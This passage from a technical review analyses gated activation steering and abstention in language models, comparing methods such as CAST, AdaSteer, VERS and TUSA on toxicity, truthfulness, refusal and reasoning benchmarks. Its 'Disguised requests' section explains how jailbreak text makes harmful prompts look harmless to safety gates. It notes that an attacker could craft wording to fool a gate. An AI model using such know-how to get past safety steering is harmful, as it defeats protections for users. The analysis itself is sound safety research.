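Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tested DSAS with poor training data by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the activations used to train the classifiers. As the noise increased, the classifiers' outputs moved towards 0.5, and DSAS came to resemble fixed steering at half strength. This is shrinkage, but it happened only because the noise was in the training data. If a signal became noisy after deployment, the gate would keep responding to it as strongly as before.

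### Harmless mathematics and missed attacks

A schedule can fail on types of request that its designers didn't tune it on, an example of domain shift. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) repeated CAST's grid search for Llama 3.1 8B. The search selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, and the resulting gate opened on many harmless mathematics questions. Another gate, which compared each prompt with typical harmful and harmless activations, stayed shut for many adversarial harmful prompts.

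The table shows the effect of several gates on benign requests, in percent. SafeSwitch is a gate that uses a trained probe to predict unsafe behaviour. XSTest contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems.

| Method | Llama: XSTest answered | Llama: GSM8K correct | Qwen: XSTest answered | Qwen: GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 93.6 | 74.6 | 96.8 | 82.9 |
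| CAST | 87.6 | 0.4 | 93.2 | 1.1 |
| AdaSteer | 94.4 | 71.8 | 90.4 | 7.4 |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 74.3 | 95.2 | 83.2 |

CAST answered most suspicious-sounding prompts but solved almost none of the arithmetic problems, while SafeSwitch solved the arithmetic problems but failed to fully answer a fifth to a quarter of the suspicious-sounding prompts. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have approved a gate that does poorly on the other.

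The comparison doesn't include fixed steering, but a gate that opens on every mathematics question would do no worse on mathematics than fixed steering with the same vector and strength, because both steer every question. But developers who expect a gate to leave benign requests alone may choose a higher strength, as in the banana experiment. A false alarm can then do more damage than ordinary fixed steering would.

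AdaSteer's collapse on Qwen fits the condition that the scheduling variable must capture the relevant difference. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that benign prompts and jailbreaks had similar harmfulness positions on Qwen. They still got good results in their own tests after further tuning on validation prompts, but those prompts were jailbreaks and borderline safe prompts, with no ordinary mathematics problems.

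### A gate that opens when the model is already refusing

At each layer, ALTSTEER's own gate computes the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and a refusal direction. It opens when the average across all layers is above zero. Averaging makes the gate less dependent on one unreliable layer. A single-layer version for Qwen opened on nearly every prompt.

The gate's performance still depends heavily on its threshold. In a test on Qwen where about 39% of prompts were harmful, a threshold of zero caught 81% of the harmful prompts, and the published figures imply that it flagged under 1% of the benign ones. A threshold of −0.1 would have flagged about 90% of benign prompts, and a threshold of 0.2 would have caught only 1% of harmful ones. A constant bias of 0.1 in the gate's readings could therefore make it behave much like fixed steering.

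The signal is also a strange choice for preventing harmful answers because it is high when the model is already inclined to refuse. The gate therefore tends to leave steering off for the harmful requests that the model is about to answer. AdaSteer instead steers most strongly when the activation is furthest from refusal. On Llama, ALTSTEER didn't increase refusals of harmful prompts on any of the four test sets, and on AdvBench the refusal rate fell from 93.5% to 92.3%.

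ALTSTEER has a different aim, which is to make refusals more helpful by adding an explanation or a safe alternative, and its signal suits that aim better. Once the gate opens, ALTSTEER gradually weakens the push towards refusal over the course of the answer and strengthens a push towards offering alternatives. On AdvBench, the share of Llama's answers that both refused and offered something constructive rose from 12.9% to 79.0%. But across the four test sets, the share of these alternatives that contained harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%.

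Kwon and colleagues also compared this schedule with a constant mixture of the two pushes at the same average strength, using two sets of 100 harmful prompts with the gate disabled. The constant mixture produced a refusal with an alternative for 83% of the prompts in one set and 53% in the other. The schedule did so for 96% and 80%, and a version that adjusted the pushes according to the model's current refusal alignment did so for 97% and 83%. Changing the strength over time therefore added 13 and 27 points, while using the model's state to decide when to change it added at most three more. A fixed schedule can work nearly as well as one based on a measurement when every answer needs the same sequence of steps.

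### Gating individual dimensions

CAST and DSAS decide when to steer, but when they do, they change every number in the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, added two gates for each of these numbers, or dimensions:

- A permanent gate excludes dimensions that don't distinguish the unwanted behaviour from the wanted one. With 700 examples of each, a dimension has to have an AUC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61 to remain.
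- A changing gate steers a dimension only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour. It assumes that the values for each behaviour follow a normal distribution.

The second gate leaves a dimension unchanged if its value is already more typical of ordinary text than of toxic text. For example, if a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in ordinary text, with equal spreads, a value of 0.4 is more likely to come from ordinary text, so the gate doesn't change it. DSAS without this gate would push it further.

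The table shows the share of toxic continuations under the same limits on perplexity and general knowledge as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used, but with a smoother measure of knowledge.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with dimension gates | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with dimension gates | 0.48% | 2.32% |

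At matched toxicity, CAST and DSAS also had lower perplexity than fixed steering, and the dimension gates lowered it further or left it unchanged. The changing gate accounts for most of the benefit. When each gate was added alone to DSAS on Gemma, the changing gate reduced toxicity to 1.26% and the permanent gate reduced it to 2.06%.

The 0.48% figure is slightly optimistic, because Fereidouni and colleagues tuned the permanent gate's threshold on the same combination of model and task. But the result doesn't depend on that exact threshold. Thresholds on either side gave 0.40% and 0.56%, still far below the figure for DSAS alone.

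Gating didn't always beat fixed steering. When the researchers steered Qwen 3 1.7B away from concepts such as football and flowers, strong CAST steering reduced general knowledge more than equally effective fixed steering did. Adding the dimension gates didn't fully fix this. Their version of CAST rechecks its gate at every token, whereas the original keeps the gate open once it has opened, so the failure may not apply to the original.

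### Disguised requests

Jailbreaks are a hard test of the capture condition because attackers design them to look like another type of request. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of computing fixed steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests. The four models they steered mostly kept their general ability and still mostly refused plainly worded harmful requests. But all four became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the training data included examples of harmful requests to refuse.

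One steering vector reduced Llama 3.1 8B's safety score on ordinary harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93, but with jailbreak text in front of the requests, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Similarly, models steered to rely more on information in the prompt followed relevant information more often, but irrelevant information also misled them more often.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that this happens because a push intended for harmless requests also affects harmful ones disguised with jailbreak text. In Qwen's activations, adding jailbreak text moved harmful requests much closer to harmless ones.

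Their experiments don't include a gate, but the same overlap would cause one to misclassify requests. CAST's gate would stay closed on a disguised request that resembles a harmless one, and AdaSteer would push the model towards complying with it. AdaSteer's ablations suggest that this push does some harm, but not much. Removing it raised the share of jailbreaks refused from 85.9% to 92.1% on Gemma and from 91.7% to 92.9% on Qwen, and made almost no difference on Llama. Zhao and colleagues tuned AdaSteer on four jailbreak templates and tested it on seven other attacks, so it generalises to some extent. But an attacker who knows how the gate works could look for wording that shifts both of its readings in the wrong direction.

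### One reading per request or one per token?

A request-level signal meets the slow-change condition better because only a new message can change it, and even then the change may be small. Kwon and colleagues put a harmless question on the same topic, and the model's answer to it, before each of 200 harmful prompts. ALTSTEER's gate still opened on 89.5% of the prompts, compared with 93.0% without the added exchange.

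Token-level readings can change much faster than the need for steering. Kwon and colleagues tracked the refusal alignment of one layer while Llama answered harmful requests under ALTSTEER. It started at about 0.08 to 0.10, fell below zero after about 25 tokens and settled near −0.05. A gate that used this reading at every token would stop steering as soon as the model finished its opening refusal, even though the request was still as harmful. Hysteresis wouldn't help much, because the reading stays low instead of fluctuating around the threshold. Keeping the initial steering setting for the whole response, as CAST does, avoids the problem.

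The capture condition is less clear-cut. The DSAS classifiers distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88, but picked out the toxic tokens within toxic comments with AUCs of only 0.70 to 0.76. The two tests used different comments, and the classifiers were trained on sentence averages, which favours the longer text. Still, averaging over a prompt removes some of the noise in single tokens.

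A reading taken from the request also can't detect what appears later in the response. This may matter little for refusal, because the right decision depends mostly on what the user asked for, but toxicity can appear partway through an answer to an ordinary prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that CAST preserved Qwen 2.5 7B's general knowledge very well on MMLU, where the model produces a single token, but that DSAS better balanced reducing toxicity with preserving text quality in longer text.

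The two methods differ in their detectors and steering vectors as well as in how often they take a reading, so this result doesn't show which timing is better. A cleaner experiment would use the DSAS classifiers in both conditions, with one setting the steering strength from their average reading over the prompt and keeping it fixed for the whole answer, and the other updating it at every token. If the request determines how much steering is needed, the fixed strength should do at least as well, and its advantage should be largest for refusal and smallest for toxicity.

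## Token-by-token gating compared with fixed and random steering

A gate that resets steering strength at every token can steer the model where an answer is going wrong, or it can add noise to steering that would have worked anyway. Neither Obule's comparison of such gates with fixed steering nor the comparison with a matched control in *VERS* gives much support to gating. Two other gates, one for image captions and one for guided text, beat their matched controls, though mostly by small margins.

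### Scaling a truthfulness vector by uncertainty

Obule contrasted a model's activations on truthful and untruthful prompts to get a truthfulness vector, then added it at eight layers (ten in the largest model). Fixed steering used a strength of 0.15 at all of these layers. Gated steering used the same strength at all but the last two, where the strength varied with the model's uncertainty. Obule tried three measures of uncertainty: next-token entropy, Mahalanobis distance, and a score for how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Each measure was combined with the base strength in three ways (multiplying the two, adding them, or taking the larger), which made nine gates.

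The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones, and the model's choice is the answer whose tokens have the highest total log-probability. One question asks what a monkey will learn to do in a human household. The unsteered model chose "It will learn human language". With either fixed or gated steering, it chose the correct answer, that the monkey will learn to interact with humans, although gated steering changed the probabilities less than fixed steering did.

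The table gives the share of correct choices. The last column compares the best of the nine gates with fixed steering, in whole questions.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed | Range of the nine gates | Best gate minus fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.313 | 0.430 | 0.401–0.410 | −16 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.355 | 0.496 | 0.472–0.480 | −13 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.504 | 0.546 | 0.543–0.552 | +5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.274–0.278 | −11 |

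When two methods answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help determine which is better. If the methods are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one. Mistral's best gate had a net gain of five questions. Even if it corrected five answers and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in 16, and this was the best of nine attempts. The thesis therefore contains no good evidence that gating helped Mistral.

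The losses are more convincing because all nine gates lost to fixed steering on both Llama models and on Qwen. The 16-question loss on Llama-2-7B would be significant at the usual 5% level if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about 60 questions, but Obule doesn't report how often they disagreed. On CREAK, a set of 1,371 claims that models judge true or false, gating made almost no difference, and the best gate came within five claims of fixed steering on every model.

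Obule also had an AI judge score free-form answers to 100 of the questions. On Llama-2-7B, it rated 94 answers truthful without steering, 90 with fixed steering, and 83 with either of the two gates tested. On Mistral, the gates scored two points lower than fixed steering. On Qwen, one gate scored two points lower and the other scored one point higher, but steering had already made that model's answers useless, cutting the number rated informative from 88 without steering to 3 with fixed steering. These results don't firmly support Obule's conclusion that gating consistently makes free-form answers worse, because only Llama shows a sizeable drop, and with 100 answers even that seven-point gap could be chance.

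### What an AUC of 0.517 allows

Obule tested how well the uncertainty measures tracked errors in Llama-2-7B on 100 questions, labelling every token of a correct answer as sound and every token of a wrong one as hallucinated. In separating the two kinds of token at the two gated layers, entropy had AUCs of 0.517 and 0.515, and the attention score had AUCs of 0.511 and 0.512. Mahalanobis distance, recorded at only one layer, had an AUC of 0.500.

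An AUC can be converted into a distance between the two groups of readings. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between their averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For an AUC of 0.517, d is √2 × 0.043, or about 0.06. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by nearly two standard deviations.

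The shrinkage formula then gives the best gain. Suppose that a share p of tokens needs a strength higher by D than the rest, and measure the signal in standard deviations. The best linear gate has

gain = p(1 − p)·d·D / (1 + p(1 − p)·d²)

share of fixed steering's loss removed = p(1 − p)·d² / (1 + p(1 − p)·d²)

If half of the tokens need a steering strength of 0.30 and the others need none, the fixed strength that minimizes squared loss is 0.15. With d = 0.06, the best gain is 0.0045 per standard deviation of entropy, so a token whose entropy is one standard deviation above average should get 0.1545. This gate reduces the loss by less than 0.1% compared with fixed steering. If the gate's strength varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the loss would be about 9% higher than under fixed steering.

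The table applies the formula to better signals, and to cases that are rare as well as common.

| AUC | Gap d | Loss removed if half of cases need more steering | Loss removed if 0.5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.517 | 0.06 | 0.09% | 0.002% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 0.84 | 1.41 | 33% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 73% | 5.1% |

Obule's labels probably make the signals look worse than they are. In "It will learn human language", the first three words are harmless but labelled as hallucinated, which pulls any detector's AUC towards 0.5. If only one in five tokens of a wrong answer is at fault, an AUC of 0.517 on these labels would correspond to about 0.585 on correct labels. But then only about a tenth of all tokens would need more steering, and the best linear gate would still remove less than 1% of the loss.

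### Does stronger steering rescue the gate?

At a base strength of 0.4, the order reversed. Fixed steering scored 0.455 on Llama-2-7B, while the gates based on entropy, attention and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.464, 0.458 and 0.457. Obule concludes that gating fails when the base strength is low, because noise then dominates, but can help when it is high.

These gains amount to seven questions, two questions and one question. The seven-question gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the gate got at most one question wrong that fixed steering got right. It is also the largest of three gains, which makes it more likely that a gain of this size arose by chance.

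A more serious problem is that the entropy gate may have won its seven questions because weaker steering in the last two layers works better, regardless of which tokens receive it. Obule measured the strength the gates applied in those layers and found nearly the same values at base strengths of 0.15 and 0.4. At 0.15, the gates' average strength was about equal to or below that of fixed steering. So in the runs at 0.4, the last two layers probably received far less than the 0.4 that fixed steering applied, while the other six received the full amount under both methods.

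The measured strengths also don't match the thesis's description of the multiplying gates. These gates rescale the strengths within each answer so that their average equals the base strength, so the averages should have been 0.15 and 0.4. The Mahalanobis results don't match the description either. According to an appendix, that measure is the same for every token of an answer, so rescaling should make its multiplying gate equivalent to fixed steering. But the gate scored 0.401 and fixed steering scored 0.430. The software may not have applied the rescaling rule as written.

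Two controls would show whether token-by-token gating helps. One is fixed steering, with a strength of 0.4 in the first six layers and the gate's average strength in the last two. The other is a shuffled gate, which gives each token the strength computed for another token in the same answer. The shuffled gate will probably work as well as the real one because the signal is so weak.

Regardless of the above, fixed steering at 0.4 beat every run at 0.15, gated or fixed. The gates at 0.15 had therefore lost to a fixed strength that was itself too low, and choosing a better fixed strength gained 21 questions.

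### A good probe for a rare event

The gate in *VERS* had a much better signal and failed for a different reason. *VERS* is meant to shorten reasoning, not improve safety, but it also involves choosing when to steer. Reasoning models often interrupt their work with paragraphs that begin "Wait" or "Let me verify", and most of these checks change nothing. At paragraph breaks, the method adds a vector that makes the model carry on instead. On 400 hard mathematics questions, doing this at every eligible break saved 29.5% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. A gate that allowed the useful checks might recover some of that loss.

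To find out which checks are useful, the researcher interrupted Qwen3-1.7B before and after each of 43,539 checks and made it give its current answer. Only 1.8% of checks turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The answer was right both times in 41% of checks and wrong both times in 56%. The researcher then trained a linear probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether a check that would correct the answer was about to start. The probe's AUC on held-out questions was 0.84 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.87).

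Such breaks were very rare, at 769 of 150,501, or 0.51%. The gate fired at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores and caught 36.6% of the breaks before a useful check. Its precision, the share of firings that were right, follows from these figures. Out of 100,000 breaks, about 511 come before a useful check. The gate fires at 10,000 breaks and catches 187 of the 511, so

precision = 187 / 10,000 ≈ 1.9%

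Random firing would be right 0.5% of the time. The probe is right almost four times as often, but 98 of every 100 firings are still wrong. Even a perfect probe that fired this often would be right only 5% of the time. The AUC also overstated the probe's performance at this firing rate. With normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.84 would mean catching about 55% of useful checks, but the probe caught 36.6%.

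Each time the gate fired, it suspended steering for four breaks. The matched control described earlier skipped equally long runs at random. On 400 hard questions with four answers each, accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with random skipping. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.7 to +0.6 points, so the gate is unlikely to improve accuracy much over random skipping. The gate saved 20.1% of tokens and random skipping saved 29.5%, a difference well outside sampling error.

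The table shows why the gate cost so many tokens. It counts checks per answer in a sample of 200 answers for each condition.

| Condition | Checks that repaired the answer | Checks that left a right answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| Steering at every eligible break | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Gate | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The gate preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones, because it tended to fire at the start of a long run of checks and let the whole run continue.

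More surprisingly, the extra useful checks didn't help. The gate kept about 24 more of them per 100 answers, but the upper end of the interval is only 0.6 more correct answers per 100. A check that repairs the model's current answer evidently rarely determines whether the final answer is correct, perhaps because the model would have found the mistake later anyway. The probe was therefore predicting the wrong event, and a more accurate probe might not have led to more correct answers either.

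### Entropy as an adjustment to a risk detector

EGDR, the captioning gate of Alvi and colleagues, is the clearest case in which next-token entropy seems to help. In the matched comparison described earlier, 29.0% of its captions contained invented objects, against 30.5% with a constant threshold. The share of all mentioned objects that were invented was 13.6% with EGDR and 14.0% with the constant threshold.

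Whether the 1.5-point advantage exceeds sampling error depends on the number of captions, which is unclear. Alvi and colleagues report averages over ten panels of test images and give the number of images as 500, but 30.5% of 500 is not a whole number. Every caption-level score they report is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be with 200 captions. In that case the advantage is three captions, too few to rule out sampling error. If each of the ten panels had 500 images, the advantage would be 75 captions in 5,000 and probably real. Separate results for the ten panels would show which is the case.

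Other gate settings support the same conclusion. With half the weight on entropy, the gate opened at 38% of tokens and 30.5% of captions were faulty. The constant threshold produced the same share of faulty captions but opened the gate at 58% of tokens. When Alvi and colleagues rescaled entropy using ordinary caption text, the gate opened at 52% of tokens and the share of faulty captions fell to 28.5%. These runs probably used the same images as the main comparison, so any sampling error there would affect them too.

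Alvi and colleagues put more weight on the benefit growing with caption length. Compared with the original constant threshold, using entropy lowered the share of faulty captions by 0.5 percentage points with a 64-token limit, 1.5 at 128 and 3.0 at 512. They expected this because entropy from earlier tokens can affect more of a long caption. But the original threshold opened the gate much less often, and the effects of extra corrections could also add up over a long caption. The results on a second model, where using entropy lowered the share from 26.0% to 24.5%, have the same weakness.

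In practice, the gate is also simpler than its formula. Entropy was above the top of its scale at about 72% of caption tokens, so the threshold was at its lowest value for most tokens. In effect, the gate applies a correction whenever the risk score is moderately high, unless the model was confident about the previous token.

### Following a guide only when it is certain

Some methods correct a model's output instead of its activations. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve a system in which a guide model with 4 million parameters reviews every token that a model with 3 to 8 billion parameters proposes. If the guide rejects a token, the larger model offers its next choice. But for most tokens, in both harmless and harmful conversations, the guide is close to guessing, because its entropy over accept and reject is near its maximum.

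Their method, TUSA, consults the guide only at selected tokens, in three steps:

1. Measure the guide's certainty as C = ln 2 − H, where H is its entropy in natural units. A 50–50 split gives 0, and a 90–10 split gives 0.37.
2. Multiply C by the rarity of the proposed word, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "the" score near 0, and words such as "trafficking" score high.
3. Open the gate if the product reaches a set multiple of its average over recent tokens.

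For example, a certainty of 0.37 and a rarity of 0.8 give a product of about 0.3. If the recent average is 0.1 and the multiple is 1, the product exceeds the threshold of 0.1 and the guide is applied. A guide split 55–45 would score below 0.01, so the larger model's choice would be left unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues tested five models on three sets of safety prompts, using automated judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. They report the preference rate, which is the percentage of prompts where TUSA's answer won minus the percentage where it lost. The table averages their results over the three sets. The last column compares TUSA with a control that consults the guide equally often but at random tokens.

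| Model | Helpfulness vs guiding every token | Harmlessness vs guiding every token | Overall vs guiding every token | Overall vs random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | +27.2 | −8.1 | +9.7 | +16.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +18.1 | −7.2 | +5.6 | +8.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +7.4 | −5.8 | +0.6 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.5 | +9.1 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.8 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +10.1 |

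TUSA beat random timing in all 15 combinations of model and prompt set. The individual margins are uncertain. Scores on one set move in steps of half a point, which suggests it has about 200 prompts, and with that many, sampling error in a single comparison can reach 14 points either way. But if the two methods were equally good and the results were independent, one of them would win all 15 comparisons only about once in 16,000 tries. The results aren't fully independent, since the models share prompts and a guide, but TUSA's overall advantage is probably real.

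Compared with guiding every token, TUSA made answers less harmless in 9 of the 15 combinations, including 8 of the 9 with a Mistral model, so the gain from intervening less is not mainly a gain in safety. The largest improvement that Zhu and colleagues report on a safety benchmark, 15.6 points, combines a rise of 36.2 in helpfulness with a fall of 5.5 in harmlessness. A developer who wanted the guide to prevent harm might well prefer to apply it to every token with Mistral models. The comparison with random timing doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness.

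The contribution of certainty is also unclear. A gate that used certainty without word rarity beat constant guidance by 0 to 4.5 points at six threshold settings, which is within sampling error. The full version, which used both, gained 4.5 to 11 points. Most of the benefit may come from ignoring common words like "the". Testing a gate that used rarity alone would show what certainty adds.

*STARS* objects that alignment methods that rely on a model's uncertainty do not protect against a guide that is confidently wrong. *To Intervene or Not* reports that the value of guidance varies greatly from one guide to another. It proposes replacing the on/off gate with a graded one that blends the predictions of the guide and the model it guides in proportion to their reliability.

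### A gate that learns its own gain

Obule chose the gate's formula by hand. In *TRACESTEER*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to set the steering strength. They worked with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over several rounds. The network's inputs are the previous round's average entropy and the current round's number. They trained it on factual answers, so it could have learned to ignore entropy if entropy had been useless.

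On LLaDA-8B, replacing the learned steering strength with a fixed one lowered multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 43.4% to 41.0%, and the share of truthful free-form answers from 57.4% to 45.9%. The scores are consistent with a test set of 122 questions, which would make these differences 3 questions and 14. A difference of 3 questions is too small to show an effect, but 14 is large enough to take seriously. However, the network could have produced that larger gain by learning to steer harder in some rounds than in others, regardless of entropy. Kwon and colleagues found that a preset schedule did nearly as well as one that responded to the model's state, so a network that sees only the round number would be the natural control.

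### What separates the successes from the failures

The gates that beat their matched controls use signals closely tied to the correction. In the captioning system, a detector measures how weakly the current activation reflects the image, and entropy only shifts the detector's threshold. TUSA uses the guide's own certainty, so a low value means that the guide's verdict is nearly arbitrary. CLABS, which beat both random timing and entropy, measures alignment with the target behaviour. Obule's gates used a much less closely related signal, the model's uncertainty about its next word, to predict whether steering towards truthfulness would help.

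The harm done by a false alarm matters as much. In the captioning experiment, lowering the constant threshold until the gate opened nearly three times as often still reduced hallucination, so needless corrections did little damage. Entropy could only lower the threshold, which limited the harm it could do. Errors were also common, since more than half of the unsteered captions contained an invented object. The *VERS* gate had neither advantage. With a precision of 1.9%, it could help overall only if each correct firing did more than 50 times as much good as a false one did harm.

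Gating seems relatively hard for software agents. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a classifier used 14 measures of uncertainty to detect failed runs on tasks in simulated apps, with AUCs of up to 0.73. But every steering method tested lowered the scores of successful runs when applied at a random step, with average drops of up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another. The classifier was also applied to finished runs, while a gate would have to act during the run, with less evidence.

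Some reports of success rest on comparisons that can't isolate the effect of timing. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) includes a careful test with five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures, but that test compares steered text with unsteered text, so it supports steering, not gating. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports better results from steering only high-entropy tokens than from steering every token. That improvement may not come from choosing high-entropy tokens, because in Eshraghi and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, steering a random half of the tokens also kept most of the effect and did less damage to the text.

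Larger tests would help too. If a gate and its control disagree on one question in ten, and the gate is better by one percentage point overall, an experiment would need about 8,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. TruthfulQA contains only about a tenth as many.

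## Abstaining on low confidence

A gate can also decide whether the user gets an answer. Abstention is easier to gate than steering because the gate only has to choose between answering and abstaining, not estimate a strength. Its downside is also easier to see, because developers can count how often a model abstains even if they never see the withheld answers, whereas excessive steering may damage text without anyone noticing.

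A gate with two settings, answer and abstain, only ranks questions by confidence and abstains on those below a threshold. To be useful, it has to do better than both answering every question and abstaining on every question, which are the counterparts of fixed steering.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper about machines that classify patterns and can reject a pattern instead of guessing. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of abstaining, both measured relative to a right answer. Let e be the probability that the answer is wrong, given the signal. Answering has an expected cost of e·W, and abstaining always costs A, so the model should abstain when

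e·W > A, which means e > A/W

As long as one decision doesn't affect the next question, following this rule on each question also gives the lowest average loss. If a wrong answer is twice as bad as an abstention, the model should abstain when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a wrong drug dose is 50 times as bad as an abstention, the threshold drops to 2%.

Unlike steering, abstention doesn't need a separate safety margin for unequal costs, because the ratio A/W already includes them. But e has to be the true probability of error given the reading, and with a noisy signal that probability stays close to the average error rate. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are wrong and an error is five times as bad as an abstention. The model should then answer only when e is below 20%. Kumaran and colleagues' probe on Gemma had an AUC of 0.59. With normally distributed readings, a signal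 that weak would bring e below 20% for about one question in 700, so the best gate would abstain on almost every question.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that systems answering questions about images and documents abstained on every question when the gate used the probability of the most likely answer, even with the best possible threshold.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

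Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 95% | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| 90% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 85% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Accuracy always rises with confidence, and the AUC is 0.81. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention. Under Chow's rule, the model should then answer when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Its stated confidence is never below 85%, so a gate that treats it as the probability of being right lets every answer through.

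Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy developers observed at that level on labelled examples. Confidence in the 90% and 85% groups drops to 60% and 30%, so both now fall below the same threshold and the system withholds them.

| Policy | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 215 | 0 | 215 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
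| Gate on stated confidence | 215 | 0 | 215 |
| Matched control (300 random abstentions) | about 150 | 300 | about 210 |
| Gate after recalibration | 65 | 300 | 125 |

The uncalibrated gate does worse than never answering, and the recalibrated one does far better than either fixed policy. Both gates have an AUC of 0.81. Moving the threshold to 93% on the original scale would have worked equally well, but developers would have needed the same labelled examples to find it.

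Corrections this large do occur. When only two options are in contention, the rescaling that Kumaran and colleagues applied to GPT-4o lowers a confidence of 99% to 75%. Under that rescaling, an answer needs an original confidence of about 99.7% to have an 80% chance of being right.

### Models that could abstain and don't

A gate would be unnecessary if models abstained at the right times by themselves. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether they do, using 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step worsened abstention by 24% on average.

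Later results mostly agree about reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to be worse at abstaining and reason at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found in *TRAPSBench* that the effect depends on the model family. Turning reasoning on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of justified abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points, but on one set of questions with false premises, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary version.

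*TRAPSBench* consists of 1,404 matched pairs of physics questions about short simulated videos. Each pair has one question with a clear outcome and one that is unanswerable because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question makes no sense. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% of the unanswerable questions and 1.5% of the answerable ones. When told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 83% and 4.2%, and its accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 72%.

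The activations contain information that the ordinary answers don't reflect. Pramono and colleagues trained probes on one kind of unanswerable question and tested them on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, and they fell only slightly when the test was limited to questions the model had wrongly tried to answer. A gate could use this information, but a one-sentence instruction is a simpler alternative to compare it with.

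### Gating the push on unsolvable mathematics

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. They trained two probes on model activations. The *knowledge* probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable, and the *verbalization* probe predicts whether the model will treat it as unsolvable. In Qwen3-4B, the probes had AUCs of 0.79 and 0.83 respectively, and the cosine similarity between their directions was 0.47. When the model invented an answer to an unsolvable problem, the verbalization probe's reading changed more than the knowledge probe's.

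They then steered Qwen3-4B along these directions on 280 problems of each kind. Without steering, the model abstained on about 1% of the solvable problems. Strong ungated steering raised this to 60–80%, both for the verbalization direction and for the two directions combined.

The gate used by Xiros and colleagues steers a token only if the knowledge probe's output is above 0.5. It sharply reduced the needless abstentions and still made the model abstain on many more unsolvable problems. They show the gated rates only as curves. The combined direction worked best in Qwen3-4B, and the knowledge direction alone worked best in Qwen3-30B.

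The threshold of 0.5 may not carry over to ordinary use. About 81% of the probe's training examples came from unsolvable problems. If its outputs are calibrated to that mix, a reading of 0.5 means a 50% chance that a problem is unsolvable only where 81% of all problems are unsolvable. If 5% of users' problems were unsolvable, the same reading would mean a chance of about 1.2%, and the threshold would have to rise to about 0.99 to correspond to a 50% chance. Developers can make this correction without retraining the probe, but they need to know what share of users' problems are unsolvable.

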